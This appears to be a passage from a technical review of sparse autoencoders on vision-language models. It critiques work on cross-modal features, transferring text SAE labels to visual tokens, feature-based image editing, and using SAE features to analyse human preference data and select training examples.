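Pairing more than doubled retrieval performance and nearly matched the group penalty on classification, without the group penalty's loss of reconstruction quality. Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial embeddings whose true directions they knew. A shared SAE recovered those directions better only when the image and text directions were identical. When the directions were close but different, the shared SAE tended to merge them and made larger errors.

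*VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a single set of features with a separate decoder for each modality. One "dog" feature could then add (0.8, 0.6) when reconstructing an image and (0.8, −0.6) when reconstructing text, which removes the conflict in the earlier example.

Before training this SAE, the method explicitly aligns image and text representations by cosine similarity. This step matters for LLaVA, whose training never compares the two directly. The SAE's encoder then computes activations from distances rather than the usual weighted sums, so that similar representations get similar activations. For instance, if two vectors are 0.1 apart, their distances from any third point differ by at most 0.1.

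Shen and colleagues also use the features to improve the original models by aligning image and text representations more closely at the level of concepts. They report better zero-shot classification (choosing among class names without training on labelled examples) and fewer hallucinations. According to a third-party summary of *VL-SAE*, the average classification gain is 0.6–0.9%, and the method outperforms VCD, which is designed to reduce hallucination, on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image. A classification gain that small could come from extra training on matching pairs rather than from the concepts. Repeating the procedure with a dense layer in place of the SAE would help distinguish these explanations.

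### Tidier image features without paired training

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* tries to improve agreement between images and text by changing only how the SAE treats images. The method divides each image into regions, grouping patches that are close together and attend to one another in the model. For each feature j and region g, it computes sⱼ,g, the square root of the sum of the feature's squared activations in that region. It then adds two penalties to the usual loss:

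exclusive penalty = average over features of (Σ_g sⱼ,g)²

group penalty = average over regions of Σⱼ sⱼ,g

The exclusive penalty discourages one feature from covering several regions. A feature with a value of 1 in two regions adds (1 + 1)² = 4 to the penalty, while two features that each have a value of 1 in a single region add a total of 1² + 1² = 2. The group penalty encourages the patches within a region to use the same few features. In training, both penalties depend on whether features are active, not how strongly they activate.

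Features matched image regions better. At layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and explained variance stayed above 99%. The effect on cross-modal features is less clear. In this table, the first number in each cell is for an ordinary SAE and the second is for the structured one. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Layer | Features with both an image and a text description | Share of these whose descriptions agree | Share of all interpretable features that agree |
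|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2%, 72.1% | 29.4%, 33.7% | 22.7%, 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0%, 48.2% | 32.7%, 36.6% | 25.2%, 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1%, 40.4% | 32.2%, 34.8% | 21.9%, 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6%, 54.9% | 30.8%, 31.9% | 20.2%, 17.5% |

Features that respond to both images and text became more consistent but rarer. In three of the four layers, the overall share of features that agree across modalities fell. The structured SAE had a larger share of image-only features at every layer, and it still produced accidental combinations, including the feature for pugs and "umpire". These SAEs work on visual and text tokens inside a language model, so the results may not carry over to contrastive embeddings.

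### Discovering shared concepts or imposing them

A penalty that encourages matching image-text pairs to use the same features will probably produce more shared features, whether or not CLIP represents the concepts that way. Reconstruction error limits this effect, since merging distant directions makes the error large. But a count of features active for both modalities doesn't show whether the method has found a shared concept or created a vague feature that is active for many inputs.

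The simplest control is to retrain the same SAE on photographs paired with random captions. If about as many features become active for both photographs and captions, the count reflects the penalty rather than the meaning of the inputs. Kaushik and colleagues don't report this control. Their classification results are better evidence than their feature counts, because a feature that responded to both dogs and buses would not help classify either.

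Even correct matches might come from the pairs used in training rather than from CLIP's embedding. One could check this by leaving every pair about dogs out of the penalty while still training the SAE to reconstruct those photographs and captions. If the dog photographs and captions still shared a feature, that would suggest the SAE had found a general relation between the two sets of vectors.

Pairing features after training makes it easier to examine whether image and text embeddings share them, because Lee and colleagues' two SAEs learn their features without information about which image belongs to which caption. The unpaired result in their table serves as a control, since arbitrary partners gave classification accuracy no better than guessing. But the method gives every live feature a partner if the other SAE has enough live features, including features for textures or tone that may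 have no counterpart. With thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. Correlations computed on shuffled image-caption pairs would provide a threshold below which a feature should stay unmatched.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether their matches could be used to edit image embeddings. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they used captions to choose a text feature, then added the direction of the matched image feature to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. When they searched for the photographs nearest to the edited embeddings, their method found the object more reliably than the alternatives did. Because they chose the text feature from captions and measured success on images, a completely wrong match would have failed this test, but a match between two related features might still have passed. For example, if a text feature for surfboards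 were matched to an image feature for waves, the search would still retrieve many photographs of surfboards.

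## Interpreting images with features learned from text

Researchers have trained large SAEs on several language models and used other models to label their features. Reusing these labelled SAEs for images would save a lot of work. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that relabelling the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, would take about half a million requests to a language model.

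A text SAE can encode visual tokens because they share the language model's residual stream with text tokens. But an SAE returns a list of features for any vector, even one unlike its training data, as the text-trained SAE's failure on Chameleon showed.

### Features of Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to images

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that accepts both images and text. The SAEs' training data contained no images, yet some features responded to them. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on a picture of the bridge as well as on descriptions of it in several languages. A feature for software backdoors was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a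 concealed USB drive. Visual resemblance can't explain the backdoor feature's response, since a hidden camera doesn't look like code.

However, the most active features on an image were often uninformative. Some were strongly active on many images regardless of what they showed. To find features specific to the bridge, Templeton and colleagues discarded those also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The top four remaining features represented the bridge itself, places in San Francisco, San Francisco phone numbers, and landmarks and nature trails.

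These examples don't show what share of the features work on images. Templeton and colleagues see the transfer as a reason for optimism, because images are very unlike the SAEs' training data, but they call the observation "very preliminary".

### Visual tokens in a frozen language model

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) measured how well text SAEs fit image representations at each layer of a language model. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2B through a linear projector and trained only the projector. Because Gemma's weights didn't change, they could use Gemma Scope, a published collection of text SAEs for all 26 of the model's layers.

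They took three measurements at each layer:

- **Reconstruction error** is the average squared distance between a visual token and the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- **Sparsity** is the fraction of the dictionary that is active on a visual token.
- **Label match** is the share of images for which at least one of the three most active features has a label that fits. GPT-4o judged the fit, after the researchers had removed features that were active on more than 5% of images or 0.5% of the text used for labelling.

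The baseline was a text-only version of each example, in which a written answer supplied the information the image would have given. In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed visual tokens poorly, with many active features and few matching labels. All three measurements converged around layer 18. The matches can't come from words in the user's question, because the visual tokens precede the question and each token in Gemma receives information only from earlier ones.

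The reconstruction error is harder to interpret than the labels because it depends on the length of the vectors. If an SAE reconstructs (3, 4) as (3, 3), the squared error is 1. Halving both vectors cuts the error to 0.25, although the reconstruction is no more accurate relative to the vector's length. The text baseline corrects for this only if the vectors for text and visual tokens have similar lengths.

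The model is also weaker than an ordinary LLaVA. It scored 39.6% on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, whose training also changes the language model. Venhoff and colleagues leave models trained this way to future work.

### Overlapping features in LLaVA-1.5

Olson and colleagues looked for features shared between text and images in LLaVA-1.5 itself. They trained an SAE on a middle layer while the model captioned ImageNet photographs, so the SAE was not trained on text alone. They then asked LLaVA to define an ImageNet class without an image, as in "What is a clock?" Separately, they asked it to describe a photograph from that class, without naming the class in the prompt. For nearly every class they examined, the most active 1% of features overlapped heavily between the two conditions.

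But the features for the photograph came from LLaVA's written answer, not from the visual tokens. If LLaVA answers that the picture shows a clock, a feature for the word "clock" will be active in both conditions. Features for explanatory prose will also be active in both, and comparing the definition of a clock with the description of a dog would show how much they add to the overlap. Olson and colleagues present the overlap as a qualitative observation. It suggests that LLaVA uses similar features to write about clocks whether or not it was shown one, but it is little evidence that features learned from text can interpret visual tokens.

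In a second experiment, which did use visual tokens, Olson and colleagues trained one SAE on the projector's output and another on layer 6 of the language model, then mapped where in each image their features were active. The main regions stayed the same, and more patches became active at layer 6. This is compatible with the slow convergence in Gemma, since the visual information was not yet purely verbal.

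### Training the projector to fit a text SAE

Kravets and colleagues make the fit part of training. Their method, VISTA, keeps the image encoder, the language model and the text SAEs frozen and trains a linear projector on this loss:

loss = answer loss + average of ‖v − v̂‖²

The answer loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct next word a low probability. In the other term, v is a visual token at a layer of the language model and v̂ is the text SAE's reconstruction of it. The average covers the visual tokens in the first five layers. Training changes only the projector, so the projector has to learn to produce inputs that the frozen layers turn into vectors the text SAEs can reconstruct.

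Neither term depends on the features' labels. A patch showing a dog could satisfy the reconstruction term with any combination of text features, including features for unrelated topics such as tax law. Checking whether the labels fit the image therefore tests the method.

Kravets and colleagues use a matching rate that, like the label match above, requires only one of the three most active features to have a fitting label. With DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, VISTA's matching rate was on average three times that of an ordinary projector.

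The rate was 0.63 on images like those in the training data and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings and other images of unfamiliar kinds, so the labels don't depend on photographs. But the rule is lenient, because if the three labels were right or wrong independently, each would need to be right only 28% of the time to produce a rate of 0.63. Checking the same labels against randomly chosen images would show how many matches come from labels broad enough to fit almost anything.

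With VISTA, the reconstruction error and sparsity of visual tokens were close to those of text tokens from the first layer onward. Training directly encouraged this similarity in the first five layers, so the similarity in later layers is more informative.

With the ordinary projectors, visual tokens converged late in Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, as Venhoff and colleagues had found. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B they never converged. Reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed high at every layer, and few labels matched. Late convergence is therefore not a general property of language models connected to image encoders. However, the Llama SAEs come from a different collection, which may partly explain the difference.

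### Whether the features are active in the right place

A label can describe the image correctly even if its feature is active on the wrong patch. Kravets and colleagues check for this by measuring spatial localisation accuracy. For each of 380 photographs from COCO, they take the three most active features at each layer and find the visual token where each is most active. Among the features whose labels name an object in the photograph, the score is the share whose token lies inside the box that COCO's annotators drew around that object.

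They compared CLIP and DINOv2 with I-JEPA, an encoder that learns by predicting representations of an image's hidden parts from its visible parts.

| Language model | DINOv2 | I-JEPA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.927 | 0.702 | 0.201 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.913 | 0.770 | 0.261 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.918 | 0.717 | 0.642 |

A randomly chosen token would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the box covers. If the box covers about a fifth of a typical photograph, CLIP's score of 0.201 is no better than chance.

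The score seems to depend on the encoder, projector and language model together. Kravets and colleagues attribute the low score to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image and does little to preserve local detail in each patch. Training can't be the whole explanation, because the same frozen CLIP encoder scores 0.642 with Gemma-2-9B, so its patches must still contain a good deal of information about location. The masks that Lim and colleagues made with PatchSAE also suggest this. Language model size doesn't explain the difference either, since Llama-3.1-8B is almost as large as Gemma-2-9B.

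### Removing and replacing objects

To test whether the features affect the model's answers, Kravets and colleagues edit the visual tokens that cover an object. To remove a cat, they subtract the decoder direction of the text feature for cats. To turn the cat into a dog, they add the direction for dogs:

v′ = v − 10·d(cat) or v′ = v + 10·d(dog)

They apply the change in the first three layers of Gemma, or the first two of Llama, and do not change the tokens for the rest of the image.

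For one photograph, adding the "dog" direction changed the cat in the model's description to a dog and left the couch and pillow unchanged. Subtracting the cat feature worked less well, because the model then described a person on the couch, wearing a white shirt and a red scarf. Subtraction gives the model no information about what was behind the cat, and the model apparently fills the gap with something plausible.

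For a larger test, they used 100 COCO photographs in which the object covered between 2% and 30% of the image. A judge model gave each edit a score:

- 0 if the edit failed, because the old object was still in the description or the new one was missing
- 1 if it succeeded but the description gained details that aren't in the photograph
- 2 if it succeeded without such details

The baselines edit CLIP's image encoder instead of the language model. One uses the SAE from Pach and colleagues on the whole image, and the other uses PatchSAE on the selected patches. These are the average scores with Gemma-2-2B:

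| Method | Encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| VISTA | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SAE from Pach and colleagues | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

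Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA's average score was 35% higher than that of the SAE from Pach and colleagues for removal (1.43 against 1.06) and 47% higher for replacement (1.46 against 0.99). These percentages don't measure the number of successful edits. VISTA removed the object in 96 photographs and the SAE in 95, but VISTA had fewer side effects, with invented details in 49 of its descriptions compared with 84 of the SAE's.

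The comparison also changes both the image encoder and the source of the features, because VISTA's best scores use DINOv2 and both baselines use CLIP. On CLIP, VISTA scored well below both baselines. The gains therefore don't show that text features are better for editing than features learned from images. An SAE trained on DINOv2's patches would provide the missing comparison.

The rows for DINOv2 alone are better evidence for VISTA. With the same encoder, language model and editing procedure, training the projector to fit the text SAE raised the removal score from 0.22 to 1.43. Scores were similar with the larger language models (1.46 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.29 for Llama-3.1-8B). Part of the gain may come from fixing the editing strength at 10, because the same edit changes a longer vector less. If the ordinary projector produces longer visual token vectors, a higher strength might narrow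 the gap.

Kravets and colleagues also used the cat photograph to check that the edit changes what the model takes from the image, rather than just making it write about dogs. When they applied the cat-to-dog change to the text tokens instead, the model described a dog playing in the grass with a cat beside it. Without the image, it described a dog running in a park. The description kept the couch and the pillow only when they edited the visual tokens.

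### The cost on standard benchmarks

The table shows scores with an ordinary projector, then with VISTA. The F1 score on POPE falls when a model misses objects or invents them, and MME perception is scored out of 2,000 on yes-or-no questions about images.

| Language model | Encoder | GQA | POPE F1 | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 | 942 → 881 |
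| Gemma-2-2B | I-JEPA | 40.5 → 39.2 | 76.4 → 69.1 | 907 → 719 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 | 994 → 943 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 | 1,015 → 1,175 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | I-JEPA | 39.6 → 44.5 | 77.6 → 78.0 | 884 → 972 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 | 996 → 1,062 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 1,171 → 1,086 |
| Gemma-2-9B | I-JEPA | 44.9 → 42.4 | 78.5 → 79.0 | 1,064 → 1,032 |
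| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 | 1,198 → 1,042 |

Kravets and colleagues suggest that fitting the text SAE strains small models and can help some larger ones. But the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, got worse on most of these tests, and only Llama improved on all of them. Llama may have improved partly because it started from a poor baseline. With DINOv2 and an ordinary projector, it scored lower on GQA than Gemma-2-2B, a model a quarter of its size.

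Differences of a few points may also be noise. Venhoff and colleagues trained an ordinary projector between CLIP and Gemma-2-2B and got 72.6% accuracy on POPE. Kravets and colleagues used the same training setup and got 81.6%. This 9-point gap is larger than most of the changes VISTA produced.

The drop in performance also depends on how many layers the reconstruction term covers. Kravets and colleagues tried several subsets of layers with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B and chose five layers, which kept performance closest to the ordinary projector's while still giving good labels. Covering all 26 layers made the labels in the last layers worse.

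### Labels for a retrained model

The main objection to VISTA is that it changes the model to make it readable, so its labels describe the retrained model, not the original. In Llama with DINOv2 and an ordinary projector, visual tokens did not fit the text SAE at any layer, yet the model answered 76.6% of POPE's questions correctly, so it was using visual information that the text features did not capture. Retraining produced tokens that the SAE's features could represent, but the labels for these tokens don't show what the original tokens represented.

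This limitation matters more to an auditor than to a developer. A developer still building a model can train it with VISTA and release that version, so the labels apply to the model people use. An auditor examining a model already in use can't do this. The auditor needs evidence that text SAEs fit tokens from an ordinary projector, and so far that evidence is limited to the later layers of Gemma.

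Even for a model trained with VISTA, the labels can cover only concepts in the text dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs. Concepts that appeared more often in the text were much more likely to have their own feature. Textures and other visual properties that people rarely put into words may therefore have no feature. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare concepts may activate broader, less precise features.

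The reconstruction term may also push the projector to discard such properties, since any part of a visual token that the text SAE can't reconstruct adds to the loss. GQA and POPE would probably miss much of this damage, because their questions are mostly about things that are easy to name. Asking the model to tell apart two photographs that differ only in texture or shade would be a better test.

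## Human preferences and the choice of training data

Knowing what a feature responds to doesn't tell a developer which answers people prefer. Suppose people compare two descriptions of a kitchen photograph and choose the one written as a bulleted list. A "bulleted list" feature could be useful in three ways. It could predict the choice, if it is more active on the answers people choose. It could identify the reason for the choice, which would mean that people would choose differently if the same content were written as a paragraph. Or it could help select training data, if a model trained on examples chosen with the feature performs better than one trained on other examples.

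A feature may predict which answers people choose, explain why they choose them, or pick out useful training examples, and each of these can be true without the others. For example, a feature that detects lists may predict people's choices without explaining them, because careful answers may tend to use lists. A feature can also pick out useful training examples even if it has no connection with what people chose.

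### Predicting which answer people choose

The most thorough evidence on prediction is text-only. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from seven preference datasets and subtracted one answer's text embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they trained a BatchTopK SAE on these differences, with only 32 features, about four of them active per pair. Each feature therefore describes a way two answers differ, such as whether only one uses emojis. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so the features describe the data, not the internals of any model trained on it.

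A language model named each feature from five pairs with high activations. To test a name, another language model judged which answer in each of 300 new pairs fitted it better, and the researchers kept the feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with its activations. They then estimated how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(A is preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's activation, ℓ is the difference in word count between answers A and B, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures the link between the feature and the choice with length held constant. Without ℓ, a feature that activates on longer answers could be mistaken for evidence of some other preference.

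A simple classifier using all the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which answer people prefer, reached 0.766. The features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier abstract on the same approach, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets.

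Many of these concepts concern style. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points. The audit for DSPA, a text-only method that changes features while a model writes, also found that discourse and style dominated the preference directions, according to the abstract on OpenTrain.

The same feature can predict opposite choices in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with AI assistants. People also disagree within a single dataset. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each annotator an individual weight for this feature, based on 16 of their conversations, improved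 the AUC by up to 1.1%.

Preference labels also can't show whether people like a feature, such as formality, if it never differs between the answers to a prompt. Movva and colleagues found that the answers varied in different ways in two datasets whose annotators received the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in topic and content. A developer can check which features vary before paying anyone to label the pairs.

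Other researchers have built SAE features into reward models or used them to inspect preference training, again on text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts a reward model's features by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. The positive ones include a feature for privacy, respect and responsible communication and another for calculations and programming. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses a model's sparse features after preference training to estimate the pattern of feedback the model has learned, and compares this with the real feedback. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares feature activations on chosen and rejected answers before any preference training. It repeats the comparison on two halves of the data and marks a difference as probably noise if its sign differs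 between the halves.

### Whether a feature names the reason

Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of these explanations against the four features active on each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

This is some evidence that the features capture people's reasons, but the comparison favors active features. Explanations nearly always refer to something in the two answers, and active features also correspond to something in them. Active features would therefore match explanations more often than inactive ones even if they had no influence on the choice. A stricter test would check whether, among active features, those with a large β match more explanations than those with a small β.

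One of the strongest features in the same dataset marks answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options, which had a 34-point lower chance of winning. People were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, because when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The feature's name alone could wrongly suggest that the annotators didn't care about the environment, though 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers to questions about it.

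*SparseRM* (2025), which predicts preferences from SAE features of Gemma-2-9b-it, is open to a similar objection. The paper examines the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to the paper, four of these features relate directly to judging whether a statement is correct, which shows that the model has internal mechanisms for such judgements. The four are labelled "Concluding or summarizing statements", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". The last label fits the claim well. But the negation feature might predict preferences simply because a true answer to a question about a myth often begins by denying the myth. Testing it on questions whose true answer is a plain yes could help separate the two explanations.

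An experiment could test a reason for a preference directly by changing one property of an answer and asking people to choose again. For the kitchen photograph, it would show the same description once as a list and once as a paragraph. Movva and colleagues didn't do this, and they say they can't be sure their features cause people's preferences. They point out that a model can learn from a correlation whether or not it is causal, so the features are worth checking before training.

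### Changing the labels

Developers can also use features that predict choices to find labels they don't want to train on. LMArena's strongest feature was for refusing a request, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. When this feature was highly active, the user had often voted for an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that correctly refused it.

Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the highest activations and trained a reward model on the resulting data. Accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a reward model test where guessing yields 25%. Accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

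This is a clear case of features improving training data, although 46.2% is still a low score and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with the reward model. They used the SAE to find that LMArena users voted against refusals, but it couldn't show that the users were wrong, so swapping the labels was the researchers' own decision. Such pairs can also be found without an SAE. In a separate check, the researchers had a language model look for explicit refusals and found them in 8.8% of the dataset. The SAE's advantage is that nobody had to think of looking for refusals in advance.

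### Holding features in place during training

Features can also be part of the training objective. DPO compares the model with a frozen reference copy of itself. One variant, TDPO, adds a penalty for drifting from the reference, computed from the probability of every vocabulary item at every position. For a 1,024-token text and a vocabulary the size of Gemma's, that is about 260 million probabilities.

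Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, make the comparison on SAE features instead, in text-only models. Of the 16,000 features in the SAE they show for Gemma-2-2B, fewer than 50 have significant activations. Their measure of drift is

D = (1/k) Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the activation of feature i in the model being trained, pooled over the answer's tokens, and rᵢ is the same quantity in the reference. The sum runs over the most active features of the two models. If two features have values of 2.0 and 0.5 in the reference and 2.6 and 0.1 in the trained model, then D = (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26.

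The loss contains D for both answers but treats its value on the preferred answer as a constant. The penalty therefore discourages drift in the model's features on the rejected answer but not on the preferred one.

Yin and colleagues report win rates up to 5 percentage points higher than those of earlier methods on two chatbot benchmarks (their abstract says "above 5%"), using 17.6% less compute than the stronger version of TDPO. These gains don't depend on anyone understanding the features, since the formula doesn't use their names. They may come from having any sparse summary of the activations that takes little compute to produce. An SAE with fixed random decoder directions, like those Li trained on vision models, would make a good control.

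### Preferences about images

There seems to be no published study that applies an SAE to a multimodal reward model or to people's choices between generated images. The nearest work, *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026), predicts how attractive people will find an image, but it uses concept vectors in place of SAE features. For an image embedding f(x) and a vector cᵢ that stands for concept i, the concept's score is

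⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

A sparse linear model then weights a few of the concepts and adds up the results, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction.

This kind of model can only find preferences for concepts that already have a vector. An SAE could find preferences that nobody expected, as one did with refusals on LMArena. The method of Movva and colleagues would also carry over easily to pairs of images. One would subtract the embedding of the rejected image from that of the preferred one and train a small SAE on the differences. The controls would have to change, perhaps from word count to resolution or brightness.

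For answers about images, the main evidence concerns data selection, and it comes from the SAE-V project.

### How SAE-V scores a training example

Lou and colleagues wanted to select the examples in a multimodal preference dataset that would do most for a model's training. Their main filter works in four steps:

1. Run a sample of 1,000 examples through the model and the SAE. For each feature, collect the text tokens and the visual tokens on which its activation exceeds 1.
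2. Take the five text tokens and the five visual tokens that activate the feature most. Match the strongest text token with the strongest visual token, the second with the second, and so on. The average cosine similarity of the five pairs is the feature's cross-modal weight.
3. Run the whole dataset through the model. An example's score is the sum of the cross-modal weights of all features whose activation exceeds 1 on at least one of its tokens.
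4. Keep the examples with the highest scores and train the model on them with DPO.

In symbols, with tᵢ and vᵢ for the residual stream vectors of the matched tokens, the weight of feature k and the score of an example are

ωₖ = (1/5) Σ cos(tᵢ, vᵢ)

s = Σ ωₖ over the example's active features

Lou and colleagues highlight a feature that is active for Dobermans in both images and text. If its five pairs of tokens had similarities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, its weight would be 0.8.

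An example that activates only the Doberman feature scores 0.8. An example that activates ten features with a weight of 0.1 each scores 1.0, so the filter ranks it higher, although none of its features links images and text closely. An average would reverse the order, giving the first example 0.8 and the second 0.1. Lou and colleagues call the score a weighted average in one caption, but their algorithm and written definition both use the sum.

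Long answers and crowded photographs tend to activate more features, so summing the weights of active features favours them. How strongly it does so depends on how much the weights differ. If nearly all the weights were around 0.5, the filter would in effect just count active features. This could happen if the residual stream vectors have a large component in common, as Brzozowski and Chung found in DINOv2. Subtracting the average vector before computing the similarities would remove this component.

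The score also doesn't check whether an example's text matches its image. If the answer for a photograph of a dog mentions a cat, the mistake can raise the example's score, because the word "cat" activates the cat feature and adds that feature's full weight. The weight comes from the sample of 1,000, not from this photograph.

A second filter, which Lou and colleagues call co-occurrence, avoids part of this problem. It counts the features that are active on at least one text token and at least one visual token of the same example. If the text mentions a cat that isn't in the image, the cat feature is not counted unless it is also active on a visual token. A third filter, L0, counts all active features.

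The main filter probably underweights rare concepts. A feature for an unusual object may never activate on both text and images within 1,000 examples, and its weight would then stay at zero.

### Whether the score uses the preference

None of the three filters uses the labels that mark which answer is better. Each filter treats an example as a set of text tokens and visual tokens. But a preference example contains two answers, and Lou and colleagues don't say whether they feed in the preferred answer, the rejected one, both or neither.

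If the filter's input is both answers or only the question, swapping the labels would leave every score unchanged, so the filter would keep the same examples even if an annotator had marked the worse answer as better throughout the dataset. If the input is only the preferred answer, swapping the labels would change the scores, but only because different words activate different features. The filter doesn't measure how good an answer is or how sure people were about it in either case.

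SAE-V is therefore evidence about choosing data, not about predicting or explaining what people want. It may still work, since examples with many features active on both image and text may give DPO more to learn from than questions anyone could answer without looking at the picture. But it can't find bad labels the way Movva and colleagues did with refusals.

### Results on LLaVA-Bench

Lou and colleagues trained on two preference datasets, RLAIF-V and the 40,000 Align-Anything examples that have an image in the prompt and text answers. They measured the results on LLaVA-Bench, where scores can exceed 100 because they are relative to reference answers. The table shows the best results they report, and its last column divides each score by the reported percentage.

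| Model | Dataset | Filter | Data kept | Score | Reported share of full-data score | Full-data score this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Align-Anything | Co-occurrence | 50% | 108.17 | 115% | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Align-Anything | Cosine similarity | 20% | 104.20 | 108% | 96.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | Align-Anything | Cosine similarity | 70% | 52.13 | 120% | 43.4 |
| Chameleon-7B | RLAIF-V | Cosine similarity | 10% | 54.23 | 125% | 43.4 |

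The co-occurrence filter, which doesn't use cross-modal weights, produced the highest score for LLaVA-NeXT. The cosine filter was steadier and beat random selection at every size on that model. On Chameleon, both filters beat random selection at most sizes. Even a plain count of active features generally beat random selection on LLaVA-NeXT. The selected examples therefore probably help, but it is unclear how much the cross-modal weights add beyond counting.

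The first two rows should imply the same full-data score because they use the same model and dataset. The implied scores differ by more than two points, and rounding can't explain the gap. A reported 115% could be anything from 114.5% to 115.5%, which puts the full-data score between 93.7 and 94.5, while the reported 108% puts it between 96.0 and 96.9.

The discrepancy affects the paper's main claim that the filters achieve more than 110% of full-data performance with less than 50% of the data. On LLaVA-NeXT, the 115% result used exactly half the data, not less. The result with 20% of the data supports the claim only if the lower full-data score is correct, which would put performance at 111% instead of 108%.

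The two Chameleon rows, conversely, come from different datasets but imply the same full-data score of about 43.4. This may be a coincidence, or both percentages may use the same baseline.

### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Reporting a filtered model's score as a percentage of the full-data score mixes the effect of choosing better examples with the effect of training on fewer of them. Lou and colleagues trained for three passes over the data whatever its size, so the model that used 20% of the examples also had a fifth of the training steps. They found that LLaVA-NeXT's performance peaked at a moderate amount of data and then declined, which they attribute to low-quality examples. But too much preference training can also make a model worse, even when the examples are good. The fair comparison is with a random selection of the same size, which has the same number of training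 steps, so the filters' lead over it can be attributed to selection.

Reporting the best result from several sizes and filters also exaggerates the gain. If chance varied each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of nine equally good runs would score about 4.5 points above their true level on average. Lou and colleagues don't mention repeated runs or error bars, so the size of this variation is unknown.

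The best size also varied a great deal. With the same model and filter, it was 70% of Align-Anything but 10% of RLAIF-V. To find the best size for a new dataset, someone would have to train at several sizes and test each one, which could take more compute than training once on everything.

Length is another possible explanation. If examples with more active features have longer answers, training on the filtered data may make the model write longer answers, which a judge may prefer. Movva and colleagues controlled for word count for this reason. An easy control for SAE-V would be a filter that keeps only the examples with the longest answers.

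Lou and colleagues compared their cosine filter with IFD, an existing filter for text that measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the answer. IFD's peak result was slightly higher. They argue that SAE-V is still more convenient because IFD requires training an extra model. But someone has to train the SAE too, so the advantage applies to people who already have a suitable one.

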